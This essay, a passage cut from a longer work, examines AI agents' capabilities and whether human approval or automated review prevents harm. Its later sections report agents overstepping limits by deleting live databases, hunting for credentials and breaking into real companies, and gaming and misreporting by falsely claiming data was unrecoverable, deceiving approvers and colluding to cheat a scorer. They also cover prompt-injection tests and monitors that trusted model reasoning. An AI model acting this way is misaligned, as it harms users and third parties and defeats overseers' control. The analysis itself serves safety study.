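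Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so even GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, earned only a quarter of what seems possible. The simulation let it take any action the game allowed, so a lack of permission didn't limit its earnings.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on paid work instead of business sense. It uses 240 finished projects collected from freelancers on the website Upwork, with a median completion time of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. One project is a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different stone, and another is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree care company.

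When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The model had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and nobody to ask for approval. More permission could therefore hardly have helped with the 84% of projects it failed. In the earliest runs, judges marked down 46% of the failed projects for poor quality and 36% for being incomplete.

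The improvement since 2025 is only partly due to better models. The July agents also had bigger budgets and a second agent that criticised each draft before the judges saw it. Those agents are already dated, because Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Agents do better when someone can check a task's result against a clear standard. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks of this kind, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These late-2026 figures are much higher than Fable 5's, but the two tests differ too much to treat the gap as progress.

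Real jobs are probably harder than either test. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tests of paid work use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with the client.

Results from the Remote Labor Index also cast doubt on using time horizons outside coding. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but agents did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

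### Small errors over many steps

A model can be good at every part of a job and still be bad at the job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps don't affect one another, the chance of getting through *n* steps without a mistake is

*p*ⁿ.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. The difference is hard to notice in a short demonstration, but it lets the agent take on jobs ten times as long, because its chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

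The same arithmetic explains part of the deployment overhang. If a model completes five-hour tasks half the time, and is equally likely to go wrong in any minute, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. Even ten-minute jobs are therefore too long if a failure would do serious harm, though limiting the model to them may look overly cautious given its five-hour time horizon.

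Real agents usually do better than this because they can notice mistakes and fix them, as Kouka's agent does when a command fails. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors leaves as many uncorrected as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. But repair works best when a mistake produces an error message, and sending an email to the wrong client doesn't produce one.

Human approval can have the same effect as repair. If a person catches half of the agent's errors, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Approval restricts the agent, but if the user is paying attention, it can also make the agent and user together more capable than the agent alone.

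### Permission follows ability

People give agents more freedom when they see them succeed. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, and so could staff getting better at using them. Either way, it would be a mistake to credit the extra output to permission alone, since staff might not have given a worse model as much freedom.

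Agents can lose permission for the same reason. The Qwen agent could send email until it sent far too much and its providers cut it off. Someone who looked only at the end of the experiment might conclude that the agent lacked access.

How much freedom people give an agent also depends on how easily they can check its work. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the nearly one million tool calls Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A programmer can run new code to see whether it works, but in law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. People could therefore reasonably give a legal agent much less freedom than a coding agent with the same error rate.

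Permission can also affect ability, though more slowly. Gwern Branwen argues that agents learn by trying things. The same applies to their developers, who find out where long jobs fail only if somebody lets an agent attempt one. A company that never allows a job longer than ten minutes won't learn that its agent could have managed an hour. This is a fair point in Wen's favour.

### When the work piles up

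Sometimes neither a better model nor more permission would help much, because the work also depends on people reviewing it, using it or wanting it. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

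Some of the extra code may have gone into bigger or better releases, which a count of releases would not show. But if users had found the software much more valuable, downloads would probably have increased.

A company can at least speed up its own part of the process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the firm didn't reverse a larger share of them. This is evidence against the view that faster AI work is bound to be worse. But the firm may not have got twice as much useful software, because developers with a target to meet can propose smaller changes, and a firm has little reason to reverse a change that is useless but harmless.

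When people stop approving each action an agent takes, the wait for human review often moves to a later stage. At Adobe, the team that maintains pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries has an agent build and check the pages in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, agents work overnight and leave pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. The engineers no longer approve each command, but if the agents triple their output, someone has three times as much to read.

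Wen could reply that this is the same limit in a different place, and that the company should let agents put changes into use themselves. For some changes it probably should. But letting an agent release a program doesn't make people want to download it, and the number of hikers who want trail guides still limits how many the shops can sell.

### Which limit applies to which task

The answer varies between agents. The table shows which limit seems to matter most for different kinds of work in late 2026.

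| Task | Main limit | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a domain name or putting a finished website online | Permission and account access | A narrow token and a card with a spending cap |
| Writing code that automatic tests can check | People's time to review it, and demand for the result | Better tests, and fewer but more useful changes |
| Freelance design, animation and similar projects | Ability | Better models |
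| Starting a business from nothing | Ability, especially to find something people will buy | Better models, and more than 77 hours |
| Long jobs on a company's live systems | Reliability, and permission as a result | Fewer errors per step, and backups that make errors reversible |
| Borrowing money or signing a lease | Legal identity | A person or company willing to be responsible |

Wen is right about the $5 server, which an agent can use as soon as someone lets it buy one. But earning back the $5 is harder. None of the 22 businesses that Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs handed to agents made a profit of any size.

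Long jobs on live systems are the hardest to classify. A company that keeps its agent off these jobs may be responding sensibly to an error rate of 1% per step, or it may be judging the agent by an older model that was much worse. The company could find out by letting the agent work on a copy of the system for a month and counting the mistakes.

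## Does a person approving each action prevent harm?

An approval step prevents harm only if people refuse dangerous actions. Anthropic tested whether they do before August 2026, when it made auto mode, its automated action review, the default in Claude Code. Through a research company, it recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, where they answered an agent's permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the command did not run even if they approved it.

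Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode did equally well throughout. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start.

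Fatigue is only part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so preventing fatigue would have raised the refusal rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command presumably hadn't read it or hadn't understood it.

People also added little to the model's checks. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved. So 110 commands, or 10.4%, would have got past both. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The lower number suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder than average for people to catch.

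### Would people do better on their own projects?

Having a person approve each action probably prevents some harm, though it is hard to say how much. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and a person who approves a dangerous command in a made-up project may reasonably assume that it will do no harm. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

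The comparison may also make auto mode look better than it is. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode has explicit rules against many dangerous actions. It did somewhat worse on the real cases of overreach in Anthropic's March test, where it caught 83%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it did not report how many harmless requests the testers refused. In a blog post the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

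None of these objections seems large enough to explain the whole difference between people and auto mode. To match it, people would have to do more than six times as well on their own projects as they did in the study.

Programmers' reports of their own behavior are more encouraging. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete things or to gain more powers. These answers are the best reason to expect professionals to do better than 13.6% when their own files are at stake.

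But 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since people also click "allow" when they are tired or late. A system that learned its rules from those clicks would keep allowing actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

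### What users do with real requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts a job, so they can evidently push back when they have something substantial to judge. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

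Many users have also let the agent run some or all commands without asking them. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Almost half of those who use Claude Code from the command line had written their own rules for which commands could run without approval, and these rules were often broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything.

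Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded how serious each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant actions such as deleting rows from a live database. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

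Nobody assigned these users to a mode, and some may approve actions by hand because they work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. The comparison therefore supports the controlled study but isn't convincing on its own.

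### An experiment with everyday tasks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions as it sorted out the inbox, got the user to the airport and finished the plans for a trip. Eleven actions were needed for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

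One group of participants approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant to decide. The remaining participants first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules set by the user |
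|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, users' rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The gap with automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Recruiters added people to the rules group late in the study, but the result was similar among participants whom the software assigned at random.

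The rules did badly because they seldom determined whether an action was allowed. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group. They also approved 24 of 56 such actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace approvals with limits that users write themselves. A spending cap works because the user decides on it in advance. "Ask me first" sounds just as cautious but leaves the decision until later, when the same person is busier. Some limits ought to be easy to set in advance, since 61.7% of the programmers in the practitioners' survey said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But users may find it hard to choose a firm rule even when it would block no useful work. Every attempt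 to read private data in Yan's simulated day was an overreach, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for such attempts.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Yan reports no statistical test of approval against automated review. In the published counts, people who approved each action blocked 142 of 238 overreaches and the automated review group blocked 166 of 308, a difference of about six percentage points in favour of approval. A rough 95% interval runs from three points in favour of automated review to 14 in favour of approval, and allowing for each person having made several decisions would widen it. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method blocks more overreaches. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the testers did far worse than the model.

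The main reason is that the two reviewing models had different powers. Auto mode could block a command, while the model in Yan's experiment could only allow an action or flag it for a person to decide. It flagged all seven overreaches, and the participants then approved 46% of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreaches, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed, including the $35 ride to the airport. In both experiments the model picked out more of the bad actions than people refused, but in Yan's that advantage was lost because participants made the final decision.

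People themselves also did much better in Yan's experiment, blocking 59.6% of overreaches against 13.6% of the dangerous commands. There are several likely reasons:

- "Read your recent bank transactions" is easier to judge than a line of code.
- Overreaches made up seven of the 18 requests, so participants had good reason to expect them. The coding testers met one dangerous command among a long run of ordinary ones.
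- Supervising the assistant was the participants' whole job, and it took a couple of minutes. The testers were trying to get some coding done.

Real use of coding agents is closer to Anthropic's study in all three respects, but a consumer assistant that requests approval for a few purchases a week may be closer to Yan's.

Overreach isn't always harmful. Of the seven overreaches, the one allowed most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the people who approved each action let through. Many of them may have thought it was a good idea, and if an agent suggests something useful and its user agrees, the approval step has worked. Excluding that call, this group blocked about 68% of overreaches, and the automated review group blocked about 60%.

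### What the request doesn't show

Even a careful person can't be expected to refuse a harmful action if the request doesn't show the harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Problems with human review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions run automatically (known in slang as "YOLO mode"), and in 31 the request didn't tell them enough to make a sensible decision. Some reports involved both.

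Defenders of permission can cite the 80 cases as evidence of what happens when people stop checking. Critics can reply that people switched the checks off because there were too many, as Zhong and colleagues also conclude. The reports can't be used to measure how often approval works, because hardly anyone files one after refusing a bad command and seeing nothing happen. But they do show that the harm can be serious, since 40% of the damage with a known outcome could not be fully repaired.

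Users are harder to blame in the 31 cases where the request was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains. Willison worries about a similar attack, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helpful-sounding program that steals data. He doesn't see how auto mode could stop it. A person reading the same command would have no more reason to be suspicious.

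Sometimes an action is dangerous because of the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine.

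They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
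| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment contained the full invoice records and that sending it would give them to the auditor. Clearer requests helped a lot, but most of the improvement came from including the facts. It was uncertain whether arranging them helped further, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. People also took twice as long as with a short description and turned down more legitimate work.

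Most of this is consistent with automation bias, which is well documented. Salerno and colleagues also cite older studies in which people paid little attention to permission screens on their phones and stopped noticing security warnings they had seen many times. Alerts that interrupt people help only to a limited extent. In a study by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Are You Sure?*, people worked with agents that an attacker had taken over. Of those who saw only a general notice, 8.6% sensed that something was wrong, compared with 25% of those who got interrupting alerts.

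### One dangerous action in a thousand

At the invented rate from the earlier example, one dangerous action in 1,000, 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The other figures come from the tests. If people approve each action and refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about 86 dangerous actions go ahead. Automated review lets about 11 through, but it also blocks roughly 400 harmless actions, based on the 0.4% that auto mode wrongly blocked in Anthropic's March test.

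Approving actions also takes time. Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each decision. At that speed, 100,000 decisions would take about 220 hours, or 16 hours for each dangerous action that people stopped. If every wrongly blocked action took up a minute of someone's time, those actions would add less than seven hours in total.

The figure of 11 may be optimistic. At the 17% miss rate from March, 17 dangerous actions would go ahead, still far fewer than 86. If danger is rarer, say one action in 10,000, people would let through about nine of the ten dangerous actions and automated review would let through about one. But the model would still block 400 harmless actions, or about 45 for every dangerous one it blocked, instead of four or five.

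A weak check can still be worth making. In the earlier example of a $50,000 deletion that is a mistake one time in a thousand, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves an average of $6.80 per request, far more than eight seconds of their time costs. Automated review alone would save $44.50, and adding the person would save only about another 28 cents if people are as bad at catching the mistakes the model misses as the testers were. So for a costly, permanent action, approval is much better than no check, but it may add little to a good automated one unless the person reviews requests much more carefully than the testers did.

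### Asking less often, more clearly or about whole plans

If too many requests make people careless, asking about fewer might prevent more harm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) shows how this could work in a simulation with 125 risky or ambiguous coding actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. When the software asks about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. When it asks about only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, even though some of them run unchecked.

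An attacker could also exploit such a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, the attack has a 40% chance of succeeding with 50 harmless actions if the software requests approval for nearly every action. If it requests approval for a quarter of routine actions, the attack fails until the number of harmless actions reaches about 100.

These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. Real people seem to refuse far fewer dangerous commands, even when fresh. If they refuse 17% when fresh and 5% when tired, keeping them fresh reduces the number that go ahead from 95 to 83 in the worked example. That reduction is worthwhile, but people still perform far worse than the model.

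Software can do more by changing which actions people see. Suppose automated review sends a person only the requests it would otherwise have blocked. The person then answers about 490 requests instead of 100,000, and 89 of them, or 18%, are actually dangerous. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues fit this situation better than approval of every action, because their participants also often saw bad requests.

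| Arrangement | Requests to a person | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 100,000 | 86 | Unknown |
| Automated review blocks | 0 | 11 | 400 |
| Automated review asks, with an ordinary request | 490 | 52 | 45 |
| Automated review asks, with a request that shows the consequence | 490 | 33 | 57 |

The last two rows are rough estimates, because they assume that people would decide as they did in those experiments. By these estimates, a person could allow about 350 harmless actions that would otherwise be blocked, but would also let through 20 to 40 more dangerous ones. That is a good trade if the blocked work matters and the possible harm is small, but a terrible one for a live database. Claude Code makes a similar distinction. For example, auto mode can never approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who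 wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

People could also review plans instead of single actions. If the 100,000 actions belonged to 1,000 jobs, the 220 hours needed to approve each action separately would allow 13 minutes for each plan. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, which may be why Claude Code's users reject so many plans.

But people don't reliably catch an agent's mistakes either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card and planning a trip. Many participants trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. One plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent then missed one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan unchanged got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. When a plan was already perfect,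 participants' edits made it slightly worse on average.

The same experiment gives some support for checking individual steps. In one task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. Letting people correct its steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. They could see the instructions and only needed to check the itinerary against them.

A plan also can't include actions nobody expects, such as the attempt by Anthropic's agent to publish an internal report on a public site. Suppose half of the 100 dangerous actions in the worked example appear in a plan and the other half arise during the work. A perfect reviewer of plans would still let 50 through. If automated review then checked each action, five or six would remain, compared with 11 for automated review alone. Real reviewers would do worse, but combining the two reviews makes sense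 because the user knows what the job is for and the reviewing model can check the thousandth step as carefully as the first.

Another option is to let the agent work on provisional changes and ask the person to review the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it. It also shows the agent what each command actually did. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and bothered the user less. But holding back changes can't help once an agent has read a password, so the system still asks before it opens a sensitive file.

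## What agents have done with direct access

An agent with direct access doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action, so it can finish before anyone knows it has started. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder who posts on X as lifeof_jer described one such case. A coding agent deleted the company's live database, along with the backups its hosting provider kept, in a single call that took nine seconds. A backup made the $50,000 deletion in the earlier example cheap to repair, but that works only if the agent can't delete the backup too.

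Access also lets an agent repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units that run software on a computer cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

An agent with one account can often reach others. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and, instead of asking for help, searched the machine's settings for other keys. An owner who grants access to one service may therefore have granted access to every service whose password the agent can find. Bhatt points out in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that an agent with access to email can infer from old messages who knows what, who answers quickly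 and who tends to comply. An attacker who takes over the agent gets this information and can write to those people in the user's name.

### Agents that hire people

An agent can pay people to do physical tasks that it can't do itself, so its lack of a body limits it less than it seems. Bhatt describes a startup called RentAHuman through which agents book people for errands such as recording the condition of a school building, posting signs on college campuses and reviewing a new restaurant. Sandboxing an agent also doesn't restrict what a hired person does.

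The person can refuse an errand, which provides some protection. But someone who puts up a sign sees only that errand, not the plan it belongs to.

Agents can also take up people's time without paying them. One user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. At three minutes a call, that would have taken up four hours of the restaurants' time. The user might well have approved every call, since the time lost was other people's. Bhatt suggests logging each request an agent makes to a person and capping the number per hour, which would have protected the restaurants better than requiring the user's approval.

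### Doing more than the user asked

Anthropic says an agent might take a dangerous action because it shows too much initiative, misjudges what the action will affect, follows planted instructions or pursues a goal of its own.

Too much initiative seems to be the most common complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving, 43.4% of which a model classified as overeagerness. But users sometimes like initiative. Bhatt describes an app developer, Alex Finn, who was delighted when his agent got itself a phone number overnight and called him to ask for its next task.

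In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose software writes programs from plain descriptions. The agent could change the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze, with instructions that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* in Tom's Hardware. The agent deleted the database anyway. SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses.

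Nothing stopped the agent, and Lemkin discovered the deletion afterwards. The agent told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025), so the lasting damage was small. He might have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

The agent's apology is also poor evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The agent said it had "panicked" and had destroyed "months of work", although by SaaStr's account Lemkin had spent nine days building the app.

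Lemkin had asked for an approval step, but the software didn't enforce one. An enforced step would probably have worked. People often approve dangerous commands while coding, but Lemkin had no reason to approve any change during a freeze, so he could have rejected them all without understanding them. Narrowing the agent's access would have been more reliable still. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent could make mistakes while building an app without touching the real data.

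Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had similar trouble in February 2026 with OpenClaw, the open-source agent. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It had performed well on a test inbox for weeks, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders the agent to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

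This is one of the best cases for requiring approval, because Yue was paying attention and had already decided that nothing should be deleted unless she agreed. If the program had been unable to delete anything until she clicked, she would have kept her emails. Read-only access would also have protected them without hindering the agent, which only has to read emails to suggest which ones to delete.

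Written instructions have some effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security exercises and found that a stern warning against cheating, with a list of forbidden behaviours, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But warnings made four of the models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test. Warnings are therefore worth including, but they aren't enough to protect something like a company's only database.

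### Following someone else's instructions

Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI agent that ran a vending machine to give away its stock. This resembled a mild form of prompt injection, since the agent controlled the sales and any customer could write to it. The reporters made their requests openly, whereas an attacker would hide them in a web page or file. A person who had to approve each giveaway would soon have noticed the problem, and a rule against selling below cost would have prevented the loss without anyone watching.

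Hidden instructions are harder for an approver to catch. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test how often attacks that use them work. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
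|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Automatic review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the choice of model mattered more, since the Claude models did better without review than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it.

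Anthropic paid for the tests, but it didn't see the scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which might make them work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's. But the tests left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review.

No successes in 720 attempts is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even if every attempt was independent. Ten repeats of the same scenario are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Real attackers can also keep changing their approach until something works. In a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

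Narrower access limits the damage even when the attack succeeds. An agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send information out, so removing either ability prevents the leak.

### The right name but the wrong company

In another case from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though the job could have been a colleague's. A much more serious mistake of this kind happened in a security test.

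Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its models with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional target and find hidden text. In one exercise, the target was a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke in.

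Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model extracted passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

In July, Anthropic considered this and two other intrusions closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blamed the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was a legitimate target and almost never questioned this. When researchers replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack,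 the model went ahead much less often.

An internal research model did something closer to an honest mistake. It spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real, but this may have been luck, because in most replays it continued the attack.

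Approving every command would have been impractical, since each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Requiring the model to ask before contacting anything outside the exercise would have been more workable, and a person who knew the test was supposed to be offline would almost certainly have noticed the problem when it asked. Everyone involved thought the test was already offline, but actually disconnecting it would have prevented the intrusions without relying on anyone's judgment.

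In the fourth intrusion that Anthropic found, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A way to hand the job back to a person might have helped more than a requirement to ask permission.

### Has any agent pursued a goal of its own?

No publicly known case clearly shows an agent with direct access pursuing a goal of its own. The most worrying of the intrusions by Anthropic's models involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program on PyPI, a public repository of software that other programs install automatically. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

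In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test this, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

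Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal beyond finishing the exercise or that it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, investigate independently.

The incident at OpenAI that July is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding. Its agents broke out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued against fully autonomous agents the year before. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The agents pursued the score, although OpenAI wanted to measure their ability. Someone could reasonably call that a goal of their own, even though it came from the task.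 Their escape from the sandbox is also a problem for anyone who relies on narrow access alone.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google have also confirmed intrusions by their models into real companies' systems. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain the model's actions.

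Human approval offers less protection against an agent willing to deceive the approver, and automated checks can fail for the same reason. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Auto mode, whose reviewer never sees the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July.

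METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved some deception as well as overreach. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if it had been in place.

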